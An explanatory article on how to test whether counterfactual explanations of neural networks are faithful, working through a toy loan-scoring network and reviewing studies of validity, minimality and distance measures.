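# How to test whether a neural network's counterfactual explanations are faithful

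## What does a counterfactual explanation claim about a neural network?

A counterfactual explanation states how an input to a computer model would have to differ for the model to give a different output. Such explanations are mostly used for models too complex to read directly, especially neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple numerical units. The settings of these units, called weights, come from training on examples. The usual example of a counterfactual explanation involves a loan. In a version that later papers often repeat, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank turns down a customer who earns £30,000 a year and says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The counterfactual is the imagined customer, who differs from the real one only in income.

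The explanation is faithful if what it states or implies about the network is true. People can interpret the bank's sentence in quite different ways, and a test that establishes whether one interpretation is true may not establish whether the others are.

### The definition and where it came from

Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for the original input and $\mathrm{dist}(x, x')$ for some measure of how far a changed input $x'$ lies from it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the counterfactual as

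$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \ \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

The counterfactual is the input closest to the original among all those for which the network gives a different output. The constraint ensures validity, meaning that the output changes, and the minimisation ensures minimality, meaning that no valid counterfactual is closer. An exact solution lies at the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the output switches.

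*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) writes the constraint as $f(x') = y'$, where $y'$ is an output chosen in advance. This is equivalent to requiring only that the output change when there are two possible outputs, but not when there are ten handwritten digits, because "anything but a nine" is easier to reach than "a seven".

Some definitions require less than the full one. In *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023), an input qualifies if it has at least some of six properties: validity, proximity to the original, sparsity (few features change), plausibility (it resembles real data), actionability (features like country of birth stay the same) and respect for cause and effect among the features. Only validity requires running the network, so an explanation can do well on the other five and still be false of that network.

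The idea of a closest alternative comes from philosophy, where David Lewis used "closest possible worlds" in 1973 to analyse statements about what would have happened. Wachter and colleagues reached it through the theory of knowledge. They argued that a fact explains why a person holds a belief if the person would drop the belief were that fact different, even if the fact is a poor reason for the belief. For example, if a woman trusts a stranger because he is a Capricorn, it is true that she would not have trusted him had he been a Leo, whether or not star signs are a good guide to trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision describes the network, not the economics of lending.

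David Martens and Foster Provost had already explained document classifiers in 2013 by finding words whose removal would stop a web page from being classified as "adult". Wachter and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for continuous quantities such as income. They also wanted to give people affected by automated decisions a usable explanation under European data protection law without making companies disclose the internal logic of their systems. In 2020, Verma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers that proposed ways to generate counterfactuals.

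### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks have too many weights for anyone to follow a test through on paper, so a toy one is useful. It takes an applicant's income $u$ and debt $v$, both in thousands, and works only with the difference $d = u - v$. Its score is

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - d) - 10.$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the most common building block of modern networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The toy network has two ReLUs, and the bank approves a loan when $s$ is at least 0.

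The score is 0 at $d = -1$, drops to −5 at $d = 0$ and −9 at $d = 1$, then rises by one point per thousand until it reaches 0 again at $d = 10$. The bank therefore approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 10 thousand, and also applicants whose debt exceeds their income by at least 1 thousand. Approving the second group is absurd for a lender. No applicant in the training data had debt above income, so the network had no examples of how to score such applicants.

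Suppose an applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 36. Then $d = 4$, the score is $4 + 0 - 10 = -6$, and the bank refuses the loan. The distance between two applicants is the sum of the absolute differences in their income and debt, so an applicant who earns 3 more and owes 2 less is at a distance of 5.

### How generators produce counterfactuals

Whatever produces the counterfactual is the generator. Wachter and colleagues built theirs by turning training around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights; their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It solves

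$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{dist}(x, x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is now a numerical score and $y'$ the score the search aims for. The first term is a penalty for missing the target. The second is a penalty for straying from the original input. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them, and maximising over it makes any remaining miss intolerably expensive.

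The toy network shows why $\lambda$ has to grow. Suppose another applicant has income 60 and debt 52, so that $d = 8$ and $s = -2$, and the target score is 0. If the applicant raises $d$ by $t$, the loss is $\lambda(t - 2)^2 + t$, which is smallest at $t = 2 - 1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is at $t = 1.5$ and the score is −0.5, so the applicant is still refused. With $\lambda = 10$, the score is −0.05. The score stays below 0 for any finite $\lambda$, and in practice Wachter and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in steps until the result was close enough. When they searched for changes that would bring a patient's risk score to 0.5 on a network that predicts diabetes, the counterfactuals they printed had scores of 0.51.

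Much depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues also trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search preferred to alter the grade-point average, whose numerical range is small, and for one student it proposed an average of 8.4 and for another −1.6. They recommended a different measure: add up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. With that measure the grade-point averages stayed where they were. The search can also get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so they started it from several random points and kept the best result. Verma and colleagues note that solver-based methods can offer guarantees instead, though only for models built from linear pieces. (The toy network is one.)

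In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues write the general form of such searches with $\lambda$ on the other term, the penalty for change. A larger $\lambda$ therefore keeps the counterfactual closer to the original input, the reverse of its effect in Wachter's version.

All these generators search directly on the network. They may follow its gradients or use a genetic algorithm to produce candidates. One simple method searches past cases for the nearest one that the network classifies differently.

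Other generators use a separate generative model, which has learned from the data what realistic inputs look like, and limit the search to what that model can produce. Altmeyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on an image of a handwritten nine that was to become a seven. Wachter's search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine, so it may be an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. A generator with a separate model returned an image that looks much more like a seven. The network assigned a very high probability to "seven" in both cases, but the more realistic image depends on the generative model as well as on the network under study.

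A language model can also write its own counterfactual explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model answers that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. This answer is a self-generated counterfactual. The model can produce it without searching for an input that changes the prediction, and it may or may not behave as it describes.

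### Three claims in one sentence

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness can be assessed only against a definite claim, and that the form of an explanation often leaves the claim open. They discuss explanations that score or select the important features of an input, and suggest that the analysis may extend to counterfactuals. It seems to, except that a counterfactual always contains at least one definite prediction, while a heat map of important words expresses no definite claim until someone specifies how to read it.

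That prediction is about one changed input. If the network is given this customer with an income of £45,000, it will output "approve". Anyone who can run the network can check this in a single run. Kalyvas and colleagues use "faithfulness" of self-generated counterfactuals to mean the share of cases in which the output flipped. They add that such results are useful evidence about behaviour but don't give direct access to the model's internal reasoning. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) calls counterfactuals "faithful by construction" when a tool accepts them only after running the network, which is correct if "faithful" means that the output flips as predicted.

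Most people would also assume from the bank's sentence that £50,000 would be enough, that £44,000 would not, that the bank would treat a similar customer similarly, and perhaps that whatever the bank left out didn't matter. These are claims about the network's behaviour on nearby and similar inputs, and none of them follows from the one case. Minimality is the same kind of claim, because calling a change "the smallest change that works" means that no input closer to the original would change the decision.

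Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual that changes a feature is evidence that the decision depends on that feature, but that leaving a feature unchanged is no evidence that it was irrelevant. The law-school network illustrates this. For both of the black students in the printed results, the counterfactual changed the student's race to white as well as changing the exam score. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score, so a white student who saw only his own explanation could not have learned from it that the network used race.

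Testing these wider claims requires running the network on other inputs and comparing the results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) define a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Kim and colleagues use the word in both senses. They score finished explanations by whether the behaviour the explanations imply occurs in edited situations, but they also describe the tools their best method uses to check doubtful statements as "faithful by construction". Even with those tools, that method averaged 0.46. Altmeyer and colleagues use a narrower sense. They grant that every valid counterfactual matches the network's output, but call a counterfactual "faithful" only if it resembles what the network has learned about the target class. To test this, they draw other inputs that the network rates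 as typical of that class and measure how far the counterfactual is from them.

On the most ambitious reading, a counterfactual explanation is a claim about the network's internal computation, for example that it refused a loan by weighing income in a particular way. This reading is closest to the widely cited definition of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They also found that many tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

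The toy network is a counterexample, at least if its arithmetic counts as its reasoning. The same score comes out of

$$s = 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-d) - 4d - 5,$$

a network with different units and a direct connection from input to output. For the refused applicant the original computes $4 + 0 - 10$ and the rewritten one $15 + 0 - 16 - 5$. Both give −6, and they agree on every other applicant too. No experiment that only feeds in applicants and reads off scores can tell which of the two the bank is using. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about scientific models: where two of them compute the same outputs through different structures, a faithfulness score based on inputs and outputs is the same for both.

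Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, conclude that tests on outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a language model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal routes that happen to agree. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the older use of "faithfulness" for what these tests measure. It argues that if changing part of an input changes the output, the model's reasoning does depend on that part in that context.

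Both sides seem partly right. Both versions of the toy network depend on debt, and a single run could refute an explanation that denied it. Finding out how the network gets from debt to score requires looking inside it. Looking inside can also mislead. *The Probabilities Also Matter* mentions a method for reading a model's knowledge from its internal state that, according to later work, often picked up unrelated features. Wachter and colleagues offered counterfactuals only as descriptions of how a decision depends on external facts, in deliberate contrast to accounts of internal logic.

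### Four candidate explanations

The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 36 asks what would have led the bank to approve the loan. Four generators give four answers, each of which leaves income at 40 and changes only the debt:

- "debt 32"
- "debt 20"
- "debt 30"
- "debt 41"

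## Does the proposed change really change the network's output?

The quickest way to test the four answers is to run the bank's network on each one. A score of 0 or higher means approval.

| Answer | $d$ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "debt 32" | 8 | 8 + 0 − 10 = −2 | refuse |
| "debt 20" | 20 | 20 + 0 − 10 = 10 | approve |
| "debt 30" | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | approve |
| "debt 41" | −1 | 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 | approve |

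"Debt 32" is false of the network, and the other three answers are valid.

### Running the check

On a real system the check has four steps:

1. Take the counterfactual exactly as the person will read it, with its units and rounding, and note which output it promises.
2. Pass it through the preprocessing that the deployed network uses. This usually rescales numbers and turns each category into a row of zeros with a single one (one-hot encoding).
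3. Run the deployed network, with its current weights, settings and decision threshold.
4. Compare the output with the promised one.

Many generators work on the rescaled numbers, so their results have to be converted back to the original scale before the first step. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, includes this conversion in its software.

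The third step must be run on the network being explained, not a similar one. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) compared methods that explain classifiers of molecules by editing the molecule's structure. Replacing the classifier from each method's original paper with a shared one, and changing nothing else, moved the share of edits that flipped the output by up to 0.30. C2Explainer fell from 0.984 to 0.688, while GDCE-I rose from 0.908 to 0.970. A published flip rate therefore describes a method used with a particular network. For text, researchers often let a separate language model decide whether a label has flipped. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) examines which judge to choose when the counterfactuals will serve as new training data, where the text's true label matters. When testing an explanation, however, only the explained model's output matters, even if it is wrong.

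The fourth step depends on what the explanation promised. The flip rate in *iFlip* (2026) counts any changed label, while Verma and colleagues require the desired one. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, write both conditions in terms of the scores $z_j$ that a network gives to each class $j$. If the counterfactual promises class $c$, the condition is

$$\max_{j \neq c}\,(z_j - z_c) \le -\mu,$$

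and if it promises only some class other than the original class $y$, the condition is

$$z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j \le -\mu.$$

The number $\mu$ is a safety margin, which can be zero. Suppose a generator alters an image of a nine to make it a seven, and the network then scores "nine" at 2.0, "seven" at 2.5 and "four" at 3.0, with every other digit lower. The weaker condition holds, because 2.0 − 3.0 = −1, but the stronger one fails, because 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. The network's output has changed to "four" instead of "seven".

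Pal and colleagues set the margin at 0.0001, which guards against tiny differences in computer arithmetic. With that margin, "debt 30" and "debt 41" would fail because both score exactly 0, while "debt 29.9" would pass. Whoever runs the check should choose the margin beforehand.

When a network outputs a quantity rather than a class, the counterfactual's target output has to be a range. Dandl and colleagues count a counterfactual as valid if the prediction falls inside the desired interval, and otherwise record how far outside it falls.

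### Which generators pass automatically

Some search methods can only return inputs already known to change the network's output. Dandl and colleagues describe two such methods, WhatIf and NICE. WhatIf returns the nearest past case with a different output. NICE copies feature values one at a time from such a case into the original input and stops once the network gives the desired output. For these methods, running the network again on the result mainly catches mistakes made after the search.

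Not every search ends with such a test. The penalty method of Wachter and colleagues can stop just short of the boundary, as in the example of the applicant with a score of −0.05. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), Wachter's method reached 84.6% validity, while all the others reached 100%. A search can also run on an approximation of the network, as in ROAR-LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the original input and searches on that. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) found that 99.7% of ROAR-LIME's counterfactuals were valid on a breast cancer dataset, but only 72.8% on a wine quality dataset. None of the other methods they tested fell below 97% on any dataset.

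Finding a single change that works for everyone is even harder. "Cut your debt by 6" gets an applicant with $d = 4$ approved, but leaves one with $d = 2$ at a score of −2. In the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, AReS, which searches for one fixed change for a whole population, reached a validity of only 0.17 on the Adult census dataset.

Separate generators usually use the explained network only during their own training, if at all. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator on pairs of similar images that the classifier puts in different classes, and adds a penalty whenever the classifier does not assign the image being generated to the target class. After training, the generator turns a new image into a counterfactual in one pass, with no further optimisation. This is fast, but the penalty only makes the classifier more likely to assign the finished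 image to the target class, and nothing in the pass itself guarantees that it will.

Language models fail much more often. Mayne and colleagues found that average validity on income data fell from 97.14% to 36.30% when they asked models for the smallest change that would work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) collected 900 counterfactuals for clinical questions from six models and accepted 228, or 25.3%. One model, MedGemma, had between 62% and 68% accepted depending on difficulty, so the rate for the other five together was at most about 18%. Of the 672 rejected, 385 left the clinical answer unchanged. Another 175 changed the case too drastically, which is a failure of minimality, not validity. If all 175 did change the answer, the validity rate would be about 45%. Checking a model's counterfactual about itself requires a fresh context window, so that the model does not see its earlier prediction.

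### Faults between the search and the reader

A valid counterfactual can become invalid when it is rounded for the reader. Suppose the applicant earned 40.6 instead of 40. The search would correctly return a debt of 30.6. If the bank rounds this to 31 in its letter, then $d = 9.6$, the score is −0.4, and an applicant who follows the letter is refused again. This is most likely to happen to counterfactuals near the decision boundary, which is where a search for the smallest change is designed to put them.

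*DECE* (2020), a tool for exploring counterfactuals, tests what it calls post-hoc validity. It first changes every value to one that makes sense, such as a whole number of pregnancies. If the output is no longer the desired one, it adjusts the feature the output is most sensitive to by at least one unit, and repeats this until the counterfactual is valid or it reaches a step limit.

Categorical features cause larger errors. A search that treats a one-hot row as ordinary numbers can end on an applicant who is 0.6 married and 0.4 divorced. The network can score this input, but no real applicant can match it. Picking the largest value gives a real category but changes the input. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports cases where the model no longer predicted the target class after this kind of rounding. Those models were decision trees, but the problem isn't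 specific to trees.

Pal and colleagues measured how much such faults matter by comparing ten search methods on four datasets, with 9,000 queries per method. They counted a counterfactual as valid only if it flipped the output and respected limits on what could change. Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from the original, flipped the output on every query from the Adult dataset, but only 45.6% of its results were valid. Categorical features seem to be the main cause. On the two datasets without them, 99% and 100% of its results were valid at the only network depth reported in detail.

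Clipping is the equivalent problem for values with a fixed range. If a search pushes a pixel beyond full brightness, the image file stores it at full brightness, and the network may respond differently to the stored image. DeepFool, which was designed to make adversarial examples rather than explanations, ran without any limits in the comparison by Pal and colleagues. On one credit dataset, again at that depth, it flipped every output, a perfect score by flip rate alone, but none of its results stayed within the limits.

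### When the output varies between runs

The loan network always gives the same score to the same applicant. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single run on the original and a single run on the counterfactual can differ by chance. The remedy is to run both many times and compare how often each output occurs.

Suppose a model says "low risk" in 18 of 30 responses to the counterfactual and in 12 of 30 responses to the original. The rates are 0.60 and 0.40, a difference of 0.20. The standard error of the difference is

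$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.126,$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.25. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.05 to 0.45. That range includes zero, so the experiment has not shown that the counterfactual changes anything. It has not shown the opposite either. With 100 responses to each input and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 0.14 and the change would be clear.

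Even a clear change in the network's output may be smaller than the explanation implies. "The model would have said low risk" suggests that it would give that answer at least most of the time. If it does so in 18 of 30 trials, the observed rate is 0.6 with a margin of error of about 0.18, so the true rate could be below one half.

Rates measured over many inputs also have sampling error, and it can be much larger than it would be if the inputs were independent. Pal and colleagues ran 9,000 queries on only 60 trained networks, and queries to the same network tend to succeed or fail together, so they resampled whole networks to estimate their margins of error. FAB, another adversarial method, found a valid counterfactual close to the best known one in 32.1% of queries, with a 95% interval from 23.2% to 41.6%. Treating the queries as independent would have given a margin of error of about one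 percentage point.

### Counting failed searches

Leaving out the cases where a generator returns nothing can inflate its validity, even though it made no false claim in those cases. Suppose a method receives 100 requests and returns counterfactuals for the 60 easiest, and 57 of those change the network's output as claimed. Its validity is 95% if we count only the counterfactuals it returned, and 57% if we count all 100 requests. The 95% figure alone would make it look better than a method that answered every request and got 90 right.

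Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore report coverage, the share of requests that receive an answer, separately from validity. One method, APΔS, had perfect validity on the breast cancer data but returned nothing for 9.6% of requests because its search hit a 30-second limit. Pal and colleagues instead count every missing answer as a failure. This greatly affects the validity score of FMN, another adversarial method, which returned nothing for any of the 750 Adult queries under one distance measure. FMN was valid on only 45.9% of all queries, although its valid counterfactuals were often as close as those of the best method.

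Sometimes no permitted change would flip the network's output. In the study by Pal and colleagues, an exact solver proved this for four combinations of applicant and network. They kept these cases in the total, which lowers every method's score by 0.13 percentage points. The faithful answer in these cases would have been that no counterfactual exists, but a search that ends without finding one doesn't prove this.

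Repeated counterfactuals distort the count in the other direction. The 2026 review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* gives a formula that divides the number of distinct valid counterfactuals by the number generated, so a generator that returns the same valid answer five times scores 0.2.

### Trying every target class

In a network with ten classes, a counterfactual for an image can target any of the nine other classes, and some are far harder to reach than others. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested all nine targets. They ran five methods on nine network architectures, six trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and three on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each target class, they generated counterfactuals for 100 images.

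Of the five methods, alibi-CF is roughly Wachter's search applied to pixels. Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE search the images that a separate generative model can produce. C-Min-Edit adds a penalty for distance, and PIECE looks for features of the original image that would be unusual in the target class. Alibi-Proto-CF pulls the image towards a typical example of the target class.

Kareem and colleagues measured success in two ways. Full success is the percentage of all image-target pairs for which the method reached the target in time. Weak success is the percentage of images for which it reached at least one target.

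| Method | Full success, MNIST | Full success, CIFAR-10 | Weak success, MNIST | Weak success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| alibi-CF | 61% | 92% | 77% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27% | 75% | 79% | 99% |

The method alibi-Proto-CF missed about a third of all targets, but it would have scored perfectly on both datasets in an evaluation that let each method choose its target. A single method's success rate also varies with the target. On MNIST, PIECE turned fours into nines 57% of the time and sevens into sixes 9% of the time. Timeouts explain only some of these failures, since the rates rise to just 78% and 17% without them. Kareem and colleagues also blame overly restrictive search settings and bugs in the published code.

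One failure came from converting a network between software libraries. The two alibi methods need a network in Keras, and the other three need one in PyTorch. For one MNIST network, the team stored the weights in ONNX, an exchange format, and converted them for each library. The converted network had the same test accuracy in both, 98.48%, but alibi-CF failed on it for almost every image and target, which happened with no other network. If the six MNIST networks count equally, this fault could have lowered alibi-CF's success rate by up to 17 percentage points. Matching accuracy evidently doesn't show that a converted network will work with a generator.

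The other eight architectures had separately trained Keras and PyTorch versions, whose accuracy differed by up to 5.3 percentage points. The alibi methods were therefore tested on different networks from the other three methods, so small gaps between the two groups in the table are little evidence of a difference between the methods. Differences between targets for a single method aren't affected.

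Kareem and colleagues also wanted to screen out counterfactuals that reach the target but look like noise. They used Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring places have similar values:

$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average brightness and $n$ is the number of pixels. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if two pixels touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The result is near 1 for smooth patches and near 0 for random speckle. A checkerboard of single pixels also scores near 0 with these weights, because each pixel differs from its four neighbours at the sides but matches the four at the corners. In one example, an image of a seven scored 0.723. The counterfactual "three" from alibi-Proto-CF,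 which had a checkerboard pattern in one corner, scored 0.451, while the counterfactuals from three other methods scored above 0.68.

A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. A counterfactual that barely differs from the original gets nearly the same score as the original, even if it looks nothing like the target class. Kareem and colleagues suspect this is why alibi-CF scored well on MNIST, where it made the smallest changes.

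Moran's I showed little agreement with existing measures of plausibility. One of these, IM1, uses networks trained to reconstruct images of a single class. Another measures how similar the counterfactual is to training images of the target class. The correlation between these two was 0.014 across 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals and −0.066 across 12,353 from CIFAR-10. Moran's I correlated slightly more strongly with the similarity measure, at 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, alibi-Proto-CF was the most plausible of the five methods by IM1 and the least plausible by both of the other measures. Validity, unlike plausibility, has a definite answer once the network, the target and the margin are fixed.

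### Three valid answers

"Debt 20", "debt 30" and "debt 41" all pass, and the check doesn't distinguish between them. But to follow "debt 20" the applicant would have to repay 16 thousand, when 6 thousand is enough. To follow "debt 41" he would have to borrow another 5 thousand, and the bank would approve him only because the network's training data included no one like that. A separate test is needed for whether a counterfactual belongs among realistic inputs of its new class, which some authors call distributional validity. A generator that never queried the network could also have produced any of the three by luck.

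## Is the change the smallest that would work?

"Debt 20" is true of the network, but the applicant learns little from it about where the bank draws the line. The network refuses him at a debt of 36 and approves him at 20, so its decision must switch somewhere in between, perhaps at 35 or at 21. A much stricter bank that approved only people whose income exceeded their debt by 20 thousand could have sent him the same letter. Verma and colleagues describe a mortgage applicant who needs to earn another $10,000. Advice to earn $50,000 more would also be valid, but $40,000 of that increase would be unnecessary.

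Programs that edit text can overshoot the smallest change by far more. *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2023) tested Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites text without using the classifier. The original film reviews averaged 204 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the edited versions averaged 29. Cutting most of a review may well change the classifier's prediction, but this doesn't show which words mattered.

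Small edits can be more revealing. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes an editor that blanks out the words with the most influence on a classifier and has a language model refill the gaps until the output changes. Among the 902 edits that altered at most 5% of a film review, the researchers looked for words that MiCE had removed unusually often. When MiCE turned positive reviews negative, four of the top five removed words were the high ratings "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9". The classifier apparently relied on the score and could ignore the rest of the review.

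### Close and sparse are not the same as minimal

A short distance doesn't show that a smaller change would have failed. Suppose another applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 30.1, so that $d = 9.9$, and a generator returns "debt 29". Her change of 1.1 is smaller than any that would work for the first applicant, but it is eleven times the 0.1 she needs. Average distances therefore depend on both the quality of the generator and the amount of change the inputs require, as Filandrianos and colleagues point out.

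Sparsity, meaning how few features a counterfactual alters, doesn't show that the change is the smallest that would work either. "Debt 20" alters only one feature, the fewest possible, yet the applicant would repay 10 thousand more than he has to. Verma and colleagues note that altering fewer features can require a larger change overall.

Ross and colleagues' use of "minimality" for the size of an edit adds to the confusion. MiCE's "minimality" of 0.173 on film reviews means that its edits changed 17.3% of a review's words on average. It doesn't show whether smaller edits would have worked. Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE with human editors on 76 reviews for which the human edit also changed the classifier's output. The people changed 14.9% of the words on average and MiCE changed 17.9%, so for at least some of these reviews MiCE missed a smaller edit that would have worked. MiCE also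 tended to choose different words, changing only about 30% of the words that the people had changed.

What a test of minimality should measure is the excess distance, which is how much farther away the counterfactual lies than it needs to:

$$\text{excess}(x') = \mathrm{dist}(x, x') - \min_{z:\, f(z) = y'} \mathrm{dist}(x, z).$$

A valid counterfactual's excess distance is how much farther it is from the original input than the closest valid counterfactual. It is zero when the counterfactual is minimal and positive otherwise. Finding one closer valid input, by any method, is enough to refute minimality, but to confirm it, a test has to show that no closer input is valid.

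### The distance decides what counts as smallest

Four common distances measure the same set of changes differently. L0 counts the features that change. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, as the loan example has done so far. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the size of the largest change.

The refused applicant has $d = 4$ and needs to reach either −1 or 10. Under L1, the nearest valid change has a distance of 5, whether he borrows 5 more, earns 5 less or does some of each to a total of 5. Under L2, the nearest valid change is to earn 2.5 less and borrow 2.5 more, a distance of $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 3.54$. The table gives the excess distance of each answer.

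| Distance | Cost of nearest valid change | Excess of "debt 41" | Excess of "debt 30" | Excess of "debt 20" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| L2 | 3.54 | 1.46 | 2.46 | 12.46 |
| L∞ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

By L0 "debt 20" is as small as a change can be, and by L2 none of the three answers is minimal.

These distances also depend on the units, and they can't handle categories such as marital status. Gower distance solves both problems. It divides each numerical change by the feature's range in the data, counts any change of category as 1, and averages over all the features. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) uses a distance of this form, which can also be combined with L0 and L∞. Suppose incomes in the bank's data span 200 thousand and debts span 50 thousand. The smallest valid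 change is to earn 5 less, which has a distance of $(5/200)/2 = 0.0125$, while "debt 41" has a distance of 0.05. If the bank also recorded marital status, changing it would add as much to the distance as moving income across its whole range.

The choice of distance can determine which features an explanation mentions. Karimi and colleagues looked for the nearest counterfactuals for 500 people whom a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) had classified as low earners. The nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 13.2% of cases under L0, 20.4% under L1 and 84.4% under L∞. Under L∞, once one feature has changed, every other feature can change by the same amount without increasing the distance.

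For text, the usual measure is edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of words you must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. By this measure, replacing "fantastic" with "good" is as large a change as replacing it with "awful". An embedding distance instead compares the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent the two texts, and would normally place "good" closer than "awful" to "fantastic". This captures more of the meaning, but which edit counts as the smallest then depends on a second model.

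### Undoing parts of the change

The check that needs the least computation is to restore one altered feature at a time to its original value, leave the others as they are in the counterfactual, and rerun the network. This takes one run per altered feature. Suppose a generator had offered the applicant the counterfactual "income 45 and debt 30", for which $d = 15$. With income restored to 40, $d$ is 10 and the bank still approves, so the change in income was redundant. With debt restored to 36 instead, $d$ is 9 and the bank refuses. If any change is redundant, the excess is positive under L0, L1 or L2. This doesn't follow under L∞, which counts only the largest change, so removing a smaller one doesn't reduce the distance.

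Two parts of an edit can also be redundant together even if neither is redundant alone. For example, a classifier might call a review positive only if it praises both the acting and the plot, and an editor might change "bad acting, plausible plot" to "good acting, not implausible plot". Removing only "not" gives "good acting, implausible plot", and restoring only "plausible" gives "good acting, not plausible plot", both of which are negative. But undoing both changes gives "good acting, plausible plot", which is positive.

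Ross and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter standard, under which an edit is minimal if no smaller subset of its changes would produce the target output. The number of non-empty smaller subsets grows from six for an edit with three changes to more than a million for one with twenty. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE doesn't meet this standard because the search would take too much computation. MiCE already takes about 15 seconds per review.

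Undoing whole features can't reveal that a single change is too large. For a numerical feature, though, the tester can check this by repeatedly halving the interval between the original and proposed values. Between 36 and 20, the network approves a debt of 28, refuses 32, approves 30 and refuses 31. After these four runs, the tester knows that the boundary lies between 30 and 31 and that "debt 20" was a larger change than necessary. This search can't find "debt 41", because 41 lies in the other direction from 36.

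### Feeding an editor its own output

Filandrianos and colleagues test text editors without knowing the smallest edit. They use the editor to turn text A into text B, which the classifier puts in a different class, and then run it on B to change the class again, which produces text C. A is a valid result for the second edit, so a perfect editor would never return anything farther from B than A is. In their example, the editor changes "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!", then inserts a stray space when it changes the class back. A smaller edit was available, since it could have returned the original sentence.

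Writing $E$ for the editor, they define its inconsistency on a text $x$ as

$$\mathrm{inc}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{dist}(E(x), E(E(x))) - \mathrm{dist}(x, E(x))\bigr).$$

Only a return edit longer than the first edit shows that the editor missed a smaller change. A shorter one might mean that the editor did better the second time, or that it changed too little to work. The comparison also requires a distance measure that gives the same value in both directions. Plain edit distance, which Filandrianos and colleagues use, meets this requirement, but Ross and colleagues divide it by the length of the starting text, so their value can differ by direction.

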